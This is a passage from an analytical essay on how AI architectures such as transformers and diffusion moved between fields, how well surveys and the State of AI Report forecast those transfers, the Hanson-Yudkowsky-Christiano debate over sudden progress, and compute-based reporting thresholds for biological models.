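Of the four conditions, weak or unstable structure in the data best separates the failures from the successes. It applies at least partly to three of the four failures and to none of the four successes. Exchange rates may have little pattern to learn, and the meaning of a column in one table may not carry over to another. But with eight cases chosen for their outcomes and four conditions to try, at least one could easily fit by chance.

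The conditions seem to predict delay better than permanent failure, because researchers can change them. Grouping data into patches produced better tokens for both photographs and time series, and synthetic data eased the shortage of training data for both TabPFN and Chronos-2. TabPFN also got around the unstable structure of tables by learning a general way to make predictions instead of facts about particular columns.

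### What a fair success rate would need

An unbiased estimate of how often transfers succeed would have to start from attempts instead of results. Researchers could list every field in which someone tried transformers between, say, 2018 and 2020, even if no paper came of it. For each field, they would decide in advance what counts as success, such as beating well-tuned older methods on an independent test within five years. They would also have to decide whether forecasting electricity use and forecasting traffic are two fields or one.

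Undecided cases would greatly affect any estimate of how often transfers succeed. Suppose that out of 50 attempts, 12 have produced a clear lead, researchers have abandoned 18, and 20 are undecided. The success rate is 24% if all the undecided attempts eventually fail and 64% if they all succeed. Ignoring them gives 40%. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before all the patients have recovered, and their methods for estimating recovery within a given time would also work here.

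Xu and colleagues compared more than 30 foundation models with simpler supervised models on over 50 tasks in several fields, though they did not set out to estimate a success rate. In genomics, their automatically tuned convolutional network averaged 0.761, against 0.725 for the best foundation model. In satellite imaging, their network scored 77.9 and the best foundation model 78.8. The time series result was also close, so foundation models had no clear win in any of the three fields. The models differed in both pre-training and architecture, so the comparison tests pre-training as much as architecture.

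Their choice of fields could bias a success rate in either direction. They considered only fields with several large foundation models, a standard set of tasks and strong practical interest, which leaves out fields where people gave up early. They also left out ordinary text and photographs, where foundation models had already succeeded. Within a year of their paper, *fev-bench* showed pre-trained models clearly ahead in time series, so anyone who stopped counting in 2024 would have recorded a late success as a failure.

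## What forecasters expected

Counting attempts would show how often transfers succeed, but finding out whether anyone expected the successes requires predictions made beforehand. A forecaster may never think of a transfer, or may expect it but get the date wrong. A wrong date is easy to measure, since someone who predicts a result for 2022 that arrives in 2020 is off by two years. A transfer that nobody thought of has no predicted date to check, so it can be missing from a forecaster's record. Overlooking a transfer is arguably the more serious mistake, because someone who gets only the year wrong at least knows which field to watch.

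### A prediction about vision

The clearest public forecast of an architecture transfer came from two technology investors. On 1 October 2020, Hogarth and Benaich (2020), in *State of AI Report*, their annual review of the field, made eight predictions for the next 12 months. One was that "attention-based neural networks move from NLP to computer vision" and achieve "state of the art results" there. (NLP is natural language processing.)

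Google published the Vision Transformer later that month, and its researchers must have done most of the training before the prediction appeared. Hogarth and Benaich were in effect forecasting a result that Google was about to announce, probably without knowing it. Forecasting the result was harder than explaining it afterwards, but their success doesn't show that they could have predicted it in 2018.

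They also had good clues. Their report described OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2 on pixels. It also described DETR, an object detector that put a transformer on top of a convolutional network and matched the best existing detectors with half the computation. The report said many practitioners thought progress in mature areas of machine learning had stalled. It estimated that, without a major breakthrough, cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 1% would cost more than a hundred billion billion dollars. The prediction was partly a bet that a new design would restart progress.

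The forecast was easy to get right because it specified no test or probability and covered hybrids as well as pure transformers. On a loose reading, it had already come true in 2018, when the Image Transformer set a record for predicting colour values.

A year later, *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) supported the prediction by stating that Vision Transformers ranked first on ImageNet. According to another slide in the same edition, CoAtNet, a hybrid of convolution and attention, had since overtaken them, with 90.88% to their 90.45%. CoAtNet also uses attention, so the prediction was right either way, and the report's running scorecard lists it as a hit.

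In December 2020, KDnuggets asked a group of experts to review the year for *AI, Analytics, Machine Learning, Data Science, Deep Learning Research Main Developments*. Dan Becker, who had founded the teaching site Kaggle Learn, had seen the result but described it in more cautious terms than the prediction, writing of the "first successful experiments" with transformers in vision.

### Chemistry and biology

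The spread of transformers to almost every machine learning task surprised Benaich most, according to *State of AI Report* (Mello, 2022), an article about the report's 2021 edition. Benaich said that he and Hogarth had predicted the use of transformers in vision, "but we didn't think it would expand into chemistry and biology."

Yet their 2020 edition included an example, a transformer that treats chemistry as a translation problem to help plan how to make a molecule. Its developers had tested it on a million reactions from US patents, and the report called it 10% more accurate than the best human chemists.

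Researchers had also already published protein language models. The same edition described a recurrent network that had learnt from amino acid sequences alone and could predict various protein properties. Rives and colleagues had released a transformer of this kind in 2019. Benaich presumably meant that he hadn't expected such models to matter so much so soon. One that impressed him in 2021 came from the business software company Salesforce, whose researchers trained it on more than 280 million protein sequences and used it to design antibacterial enzymes. Some performed much like natural enzymes, although only 44% of their sequence was similar.

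In another of the eight predictions, Hogarth and Benaich expected DeepMind to make "a major breakthrough in structural biology and drug discovery beyond AlphaFold", and in 2021 they cited AlphaFold 2 as evidence that this had come true. When they made the prediction, DeepMind had already competed in CASP, but the results were not yet public. They predicted that attention would succeed outside language and that DeepMind would make a breakthrough in biology, but they did not connect the two.

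None of the eight predictions concerned programming, even though the report described language models that turned English into code. It also described a model that was trained on GitHub projects and correctly translated 90% of a set of C++ functions into Java. None of the predictions mentioned diffusion either, although Ho and colleagues had published their image model four months earlier.

### How good is the authors' record?

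The State of AI Report scorecard now covers 69 graded predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count for half. An earlier version, with 59 graded predictions, gave 53%. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, though it publishes the misses too.

A record of about one in two is respectable if the predictions were difficult, but nobody has measured how difficult they were. The best evidence for 2020 is *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median forecast among 31 forecasters was that four of the eight predictions would be judged true, and five were. The question opened in November, after the Vision Transformer had appeared, and closed a month after AlphaFold 2 was announced, so many of the forecasters could have known the outcome of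 two of the predictions. Forecasters gave only a total, so their answers don't show how likely they thought the move into vision was.

The reports are more useful as a record of what their authors predicted, and when, than as technical assessments. The 2021 edition presented the frozen GPT-2 experiment as more evidence that transformers are general-purpose, although Rothermel and colleagues had already shown that its central comparison was unsound. Both authors also disclosed stakes in companies whose work they discussed, including Hogarth's investment in PostEra, which uses AI to plan how to make molecules.

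### A survey from before the transformer

Surveys of researchers go back further and include probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, a year before the transformer paper. It asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and at least 24 people answered for each task.

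Respondents gave three points on a timeline, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ *F*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)

Here *F*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the probability that person *i* gives to the task being feasible within *t* years, and *n* is the number of people. The headline forecast is the time at which *F* reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance that the task will be feasible within eight years at 90%, 45% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the forecast is eight years, even though the three disagree widely.

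These are the forecasts for code, images and science, with laundry for comparison:

| Task | Years from 2016 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs such as quicksort | 8.2 | Summer 2024 |
| Recognise a new kind of object after seeing one picture | 9.4 | Late 2025 |
| Turn a short video into a realistic video from another angle | 11.6 | About the start of 2028 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 14.8 | Spring 2031 |
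| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | About the start of 2022 |

### When could AI write quicksort?

Programming students learn quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order. Codex, which OpenAI described in July 2021, could write short Python functions from a description. The forecast date was about three years too late if Codex counts, or about four if GPT-3's simple programs of 2020 count.

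The full question was harder than its short name suggests, because the system would be given only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. Codex's training data almost certainly included many copies of the algorithm, so the model could have reproduced it from memory. On a strict reading, Codex's results don't establish when AI met the condition.

The date also depends on what "feasible" means. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a later survey in the same series, defined a feasible task as one that a leading laboratory could do in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, a task becomes feasible before anyone demonstrates it, so the forecast would look even later.

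The later survey, in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 researchers and repeated all 32 tasks, whether or not its organisers thought AI could already do them. In one version of the quicksort question, the typical forecast was about two and a half years earlier than in the 2022 survey, though the change was not statistically clear. Codex came out before both surveys, so researchers may have been slow to take account of it.

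### Images, physical laws and laundry

The forecast for video from a new angle may have been even less accurate. By 2021, Hogarth and Benaich were reporting remarkable progress from NeRF, a method that learns a scene from several pictures and draws it from new viewpoints. NeRF may not have met every condition in the survey, which allowed the system only a short video. But if it came close, the researchers' forecast was about seven years too late. NeRF used a plain feed-forward network rather than a transformer, so a capability can arrive early without an architecture moving from one field to another.

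Other predicted dates moved later. In 2016, researchers expected AI to work out the laws of a virtual world by about 2031. In 2023, they expected it to take another 12 years, until 2035. They had expected AI to fold laundry by 2022, but the 2023 survey still listed this among the tasks likely to become feasible within ten years. Researchers seem to have expected code too late and household robots too early, though a few items are not enough to establish a pattern.

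In 2017 the survey's organisers wrote that milestones due in the next decade would help show how reliable individual experts were. Respondents had expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones by mid-2026, so those forecasts are now old enough to score. To score them fairly, someone would have to settle for each task the kind of dispute that surrounds quicksort.

### What nobody asked

Neither survey asked about predicting protein structures, generating pictures from written descriptions or forecasting the weather. The results therefore contain no forecasts that AlphaFold 2 or Stable Diffusion could have proved wrong, however much AlphaFold 2 surprised biologists. Some respondents might have given good answers if asked.

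The organisers developed the 2016 questions through interviews with machine learning researchers, so the list gives some idea of what those researchers were thinking about. Its milestones are about matching or beating human performance, so it favours things people do, such as writing essays, folding laundry and playing poker. Predicting a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence fits this format badly, because nobody can do it by looking at the sequence. A list like this is likely to miss transfers into science.

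The surveys also asked about abilities, not designs. In 2016 they could not have asked about the transformer, which didn't exist yet. A researcher could predict that AI would write programs by 2024 without knowing whether the architecture would come from language, vision or somewhere else, so a correct date would not have been evidence that the researcher foresaw the transfer.

The closest any survey came to a question about causes was in 2023, when researchers judged how AI progress would have been affected if the past decade had brought only half as much of one input, such as funding, training data or progress in algorithms. On average, they thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress most, and that halving progress in algorithms or researchers' effort would have slowed it least. Architecture transfers could count as either algorithmic progress or researchers'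 effort, so their importance can't be estimated separately from these answers.

An open question in the same survey asked for an existing occupation that would be among the last that machines could fully take over. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. That category is broad, and some respondents may have been thinking of mathematicians or AI researchers. Still, more than two years after Codex, many experts evidently did not take success at writing short programs as a sign that machines would soon take over the whole occupation.

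### How much a survey date means

A three-year timing error is hard to interpret because the wording of a question can change the forecast by more than that. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the others gave years for fixed probabilities. The two versions should produce the same forecast. But when the organisers asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the first version produced a forecast of 34 years and the second 17. Effects of this kind appeared in all the forecasting questions in the 2016 survey, and its forecast of 8.2 years for quicksort is an average over both versions.

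The wording of the question mattered even more. Researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2047 when asked about all tasks, but by 2116 when asked about all occupations. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap, and they describe their respondents as experts in AI with no known special skill at forecasting. They cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues suspect that quantitative training makes researchers less vulnerable to this, and note that averages of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate.

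Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines would do every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. The Vision Transformer, AlphaFold 2, Codex and the first diffusion models to make convincing pictures all appeared in that time. In the next survey, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The earlier transfers seem to have had little effect on what researchers expected of AI in general, while the release of a product that anyone could try may have had a large effect. This explanation is a guess, because the surveys didn't ask people why they had changed their minds.

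### Inventors, specialists and outsiders

The main forecasts differ in who made them, how far ahead they looked and what they left out.

| Who and when | What they expected | Timing | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2016 | Simple programs by 2024 | Perhaps three years too late | Nobody asked about proteins or pictures from text |
| The transformer's inventors, 2017 | Uses in images, audio and video | No date | Proteins |
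| AlQuraishi, December 2018 | A score of about 85 on hard proteins in four years | Two years too late | The precision of the results, and any role for attention |
| Hogarth and Benaich, October 2020 | Records in vision within a year | Correct | Transformers in biology |

The inventors named the right kinds of data early but made few firm predictions. AlQuraishi could give a date because his field had measured its progress for decades, which gave him a trend to extend. Outsiders such as Hogarth and Benaich could see several fields at once, and they made their prediction shortly before the results in vision appeared. A forecast made weeks ahead should be more accurate than one made years ahead, so the table can't show which group is better at forecasting.

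It also leaves out private expectations, such as Dosovitskiy's for ViT, which became public only afterwards. People inside a laboratory probably know more about an approaching transfer than anyone outside, and have good reasons not to publish what they know.

Of these forecasts, only the one about vision includes a type of architecture, a new field and a deadline, and it gives no probability. The surveys give probabilities and dates but don't specify architectures. AlQuraishi gave a score and a date, also without specifying an architecture. There are too few complete forecasts to check whether transfers that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

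Failed forecasts are even harder to find, such as any predicting that transformers would outperform decision trees on tabular data by 2022. Without them, nobody can tell whether the people who were right about transformers in vision had better judgement or were just more enthusiastic.

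## Whether AI progress comes in sudden steps

Few people forecast particular transfers, but some have argued for decades about whether AI progress in general comes in sudden steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, holds that a few insights can produce abrupt gains that extrapolating from past trends would miss. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks progress is mostly the sum of many small advances. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects that when many people work on a valuable problem, someone will usually build a weaker solution before a strong one.

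The main question is whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Architecture transfers are relevant to only part of that question, namely whether one design change can greatly raise performance and whether anyone sees it coming.

### Hanson and the thousands of small insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself explosively.) One of Hanson's early examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson reasoned that if a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding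 in the early 1970s and broke up. He concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

He called a design "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices more than on many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed that lumpiness affects how far the best competitor gets ahead, but they disagreed about how lumpy the design of intelligence is.

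Hanson had already proposed a test, which Yudkowsky (1998) quotes in the mailing-list message *Re: Singularity*. If half a dozen big insights explained most AI progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. The transformer's formulas fit on a page, but someone who knew only those formulas could not have built GPT-3 or the Vision Transformer, which also needed large datasets, carefully chosen training settings and fast software.

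In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture deserved only small credit for recent ones. AlexNet, trained on graphics processors, fitted this description well a year later. Hanson also thought AI's main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and took an interest in Cyc, a large database of facts about the world. Yudkowsky doubted Cyc, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which grades the two men's predictions, lists its poor prospects among the easier points to judge. Hanson's broader claim about knowledge held up better, since adding more code to the training data greatly improved models' programming.

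The transformer fits less well with another of Robin Hanson's beliefs. He thought the human brain had many modules with differing structures, according to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says most of the value in tools is in the more specific ones and expects the same of intelligence. These views would not lead one to expect a single kind of layer to work on text, pictures and code, although using it for proteins did require a good deal of redesign.

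### Yudkowsky and the missing last piece

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed whether AI progress comes in sudden steps in an online chat on 14 September 2021. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky mainly argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. He said AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in Go. He also argued that people can always find something that changed gradually in hindsight, but that this doesn't mean the results were gradual.

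His clearest illustration is a nuclear pile, where a tiny change in design can turn a chain reaction that dies out into one that runs away. If each neutron releases *k* new ones on average, the number after *n* generations is the starting number multiplied by *k*<sup>*n*</sup>. After 10,000 generations, *k* = 0.999 leaves about 0.005% of the original neutrons, while *k* = 1.001 multiplies them about 22,000 times.

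The mathematics is right, but it applies to processes that build on their own output, such as the self-improving AI Yudkowsky had in mind. Neither the Vision Transformer nor AlphaFold 2 redesigned itself, so they can support only his weaker claim that small changes in design sometimes have large effects.

He cited transformers as a key insight in text prediction, and said many abilities seemed to emerge at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He said Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level of ability. He also said AlphaFold 2 had shocked its field, even after the first AlphaFold had done so, by combining many pieces that had precedents elsewhere. He thought only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

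AlphaFold 2 is his best example, but it also fits the view of Hanson, who in 2011 credited recent AI successes to a better ability to integrate many small contributions. The two would disagree about how long one laboratory can keep that ability to itself. In 2008, Hanson listed information leaks among the factors that narrow a leader's advantage. DeepMind's large lead was short-lived, since David Baker's group came close to AlphaFold 2's performance within months after hearing only an outline of the method.

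### Christiano and the crowded field

Christiano disputed most of these examples. He said the first version of Codex was almost useless, and he expected such models to improve steadily as developers scaled them up. On this view, a model seems to appear suddenly mainly because of when a company decides to release it. He guessed that AlphaFold 2 had fairly little value, but said he didn't know what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem.

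Christiano expected transformers to show only a small jump in graphs of performance against model size. He said they had helped significantly with existing tasks, but not hugely compared with building larger models. A week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky again compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Christiano estimated that an LSTM with continuing minor fixes lagged about threefold behind a transformer. Gundlach's team later measured a gap of 8- to 29-fold that widened with scale, so his figure looks low for the LSTMs they tested. But he also expected careful adjustments to keep recurrent networks competitive for longer, and the redesigned xLSTM gives that prediction some support.

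Yudkowsky replied that an important new technology might not suddenly improve performance on existing tasks. It could begin by generalising to some unpopular task on which it improved much faster with scale. This fairly describes some architecture transfers, and anyone who watched only the field where the design began would miss them.

Christiano's own rule was that big jumps happen where few people work. He saw none in translation or image recognition, only "a long slog". Go was a harder case for him. He estimated that DeepMind's 2017 Go program was 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, which gives

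3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years

He started at five or six years and settled on about ten, allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings. Even that figure meets AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. Christiano attributed the jump to DeepMind assigning a large team, whereas individual programmers had written the earlier programs. Yudkowsky suspected that someone could always find a measure afterwards that made the past look predictable.

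Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined the discussions, illustrated Christiano's position with the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Its first flight could be a sudden jump in height flown, which almost nobody had been trying to improve, but not in the cost of travelling a mile, which many people had been trying to reduce. Image transformers fit this pattern well, since they improved dramatically in 2020 while the record that large teams were competing over barely improved.

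In a later instalment, Carl Shulman, another researcher, gave Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky a statistical version of the argument. He said that when thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, individual ideas mostly average out into steady progress. He described AlexNet and the move to graphics processors as an unusually favourable step, but not an unprecedented one.

### Arthur and the reuse of parts

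Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view as a chain in which each technology provides a starting point for the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. This view still allows for important new things. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a similar but fuller account in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argued that every new technology combines existing ones and then becomes a possible component of others. The number of possible combinations therefore grows as the stock of parts grows.

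In 2006 Arthur and Wolfgang Polak had tested the idea in a simulation. The computer joined simple logic circuits at random and kept any that met a need from a fixed list. Over many steps it built complicated circuits, such as ones that add numbers, by first finding simpler useful circuits and reusing them as parts.

AI architectures closely fit Arthur's account of new technologies as combinations of existing ones. The 2017 transformer combined attention from translation systems with shortcut connections from image networks. The 2020 diffusion model and AlphaFold 2 also combined parts from several fields, though AlphaFold 2 added new parts as well.

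This doesn't settle whether progress is sudden. Hanson noted in 2011 that new AI architectures were almost always rearrangements of older concepts, and took this as a reason to expect little from them. Arthur thought major inventions come about through recombination. Familiar parts can work much better together than separately, and an observer who recognises every part may still not know which combination will work.

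### Was a weaker version visible?

The disagreement is easier to test by asking the same three questions about every transfer. Did a weaker version exist beforehand, who could see it, and was the field receiving serious investment? The entries in the investment column are rough judgements.

| Transfer | Weaker version | Who could see it | Investment in the problem | Jump in the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
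| Transformers for images, 2020 | Image Transformer, attention-only networks, Image GPT | Anyone who read machine learning papers | Heavy | None |
| Attention for protein structure, 2020 | First AlphaFold, protein language models | Specialists, but the new design only inside DeepMind | Long academic effort, one large company | Half a year to 13 years |
| Diffusion for images, 2020 | The 2015 model, score matching | Specialists, most of whom preferred adversarial networks | Heavy in image generation, light in diffusion | Almost none |
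| Transformers for code, 2021 | Deep TabNine, GPT-3 | The public, though OpenAI saw GPT-3's programs first | Moderate | Unknown, since the main test was new |

All four had visible precursors, as Christiano would expect, and the two problems with heavy investment had the smallest jumps. Proteins are harder to classify. If decades of work by many academic groups count as serious investment, AlphaFold 2 is evidence against him, at least on the longer trend. If only large commercial spending counts, protein structure prediction was the kind of neglected field where he expects jumps. Unless he says in advance how much investment makes a field crowded, he could explain away any jump.

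The precursors would not have been enough to forecast the successes. Adversarial networks for text and early transformers for time series also showed promising results, but the adversarial networks never took over and the transformers lost to simple linear models. Someone who expected every weak early version to lead to a success would have been wrong many times.

### What would count against each view

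In the 2021 chats, Yudkowsky and Christiano failed to agree on a bet, partly because both expected existing trends to hold for the next few years. Yudkowsky said he could not have predicted in 2015 that Go would be the field to break its trend. He thought their disagreement would show more clearly across a collection of benchmarks. Cotra suggested choosing the benchmarks in advance and counting how many rose above their trends within two or three years. If hardly any did over several rounds, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's belief that such breaks are common. He could still be right about a single self-improving AI, which these benchmarks would not test.

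Christiano and Yudkowsky later agreed on a narrower bet, which Christiano wrote up in early 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. It was on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That counts in Yudkowsky's favour, though one result can't settle a dispute about how often trends break.

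It would count heavily against Hanson's view if one design change, with data, computing power and training held equal, repeatedly produced most of the gain in unrelated fields. The transformer did something like this in language. In images, convolutional networks caught up once they had the same resources, and in code, most of the progress came after the architecture was in place. So far the record supports Hanson's view of how progress accumulates, but gives less support to his view of how specialised the tools would be.

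The strongest evidence against Christiano's view would be a system that moved years ahead on a task large companies were already spending heavily to improve, with no earlier product nearly as good. Arthur's account is harder to test because almost any machine has some familiar parts. Refuting it would require a successful architecture whose main components had never been used anywhere before.

### Monitoring small results or measuring capability

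If transfers are usually visible early, governments and laboratories can get warning cheaply by following small-scale results in new fields. They would need to test a promising design at several sizes, since its advantage may appear only at scale, and to measure particular abilities as well as average loss, which changes more smoothly. If the important transfers happen inside one company, published results won't give enough warning, and regulators will have to base rules on what a finished model can do.

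A reporting threshold based on training computation is a compromise between these approaches. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Developers of models above either threshold had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The lower threshold made sense because a specialised model can be powerful in biology with far less computation than a chatbot uses.

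AlphaFold 2, the most surprising transfer in biology, used too little computation to trigger a report under the order. DeepMind trained the final model on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed about 7.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. AlphaFold 2 was not the kind of danger the order was meant to address, and it learnt from structures as well as sequences. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, used about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well above the threshold.

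Better architectures also make a fixed compute threshold less strict over time. If a new design needs 29 times less computation, the largest gap measured between LSTMs and transformers, then a result that once took 10<sup>23</sup> operations takes about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Regulators would have to lower the threshold whenever efficiency improved, which would still require them to follow the research.

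President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. Later rules have focused on general models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to broadly trained models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models and exempts models developed solely for scientific research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have voluntary frameworks that rely more on measured capability, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they apply these mainly to their own most capable general models. A specialised protein or DNA model from a university or start-up therefore usually falls outside all of these laws and frameworks.

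Extending capability tests to specialised models would be difficult. Evaluators can check a chatbot's answers against what experts know, but a biological design model may produce a sequence that nobody has made, and testing whether it works could mean creating something dangerous. Evaluators would probably have to use harmless substitutes, such as asking the model to improve a safe enzyme, and then judge how far the result applies to toxins or viruses.
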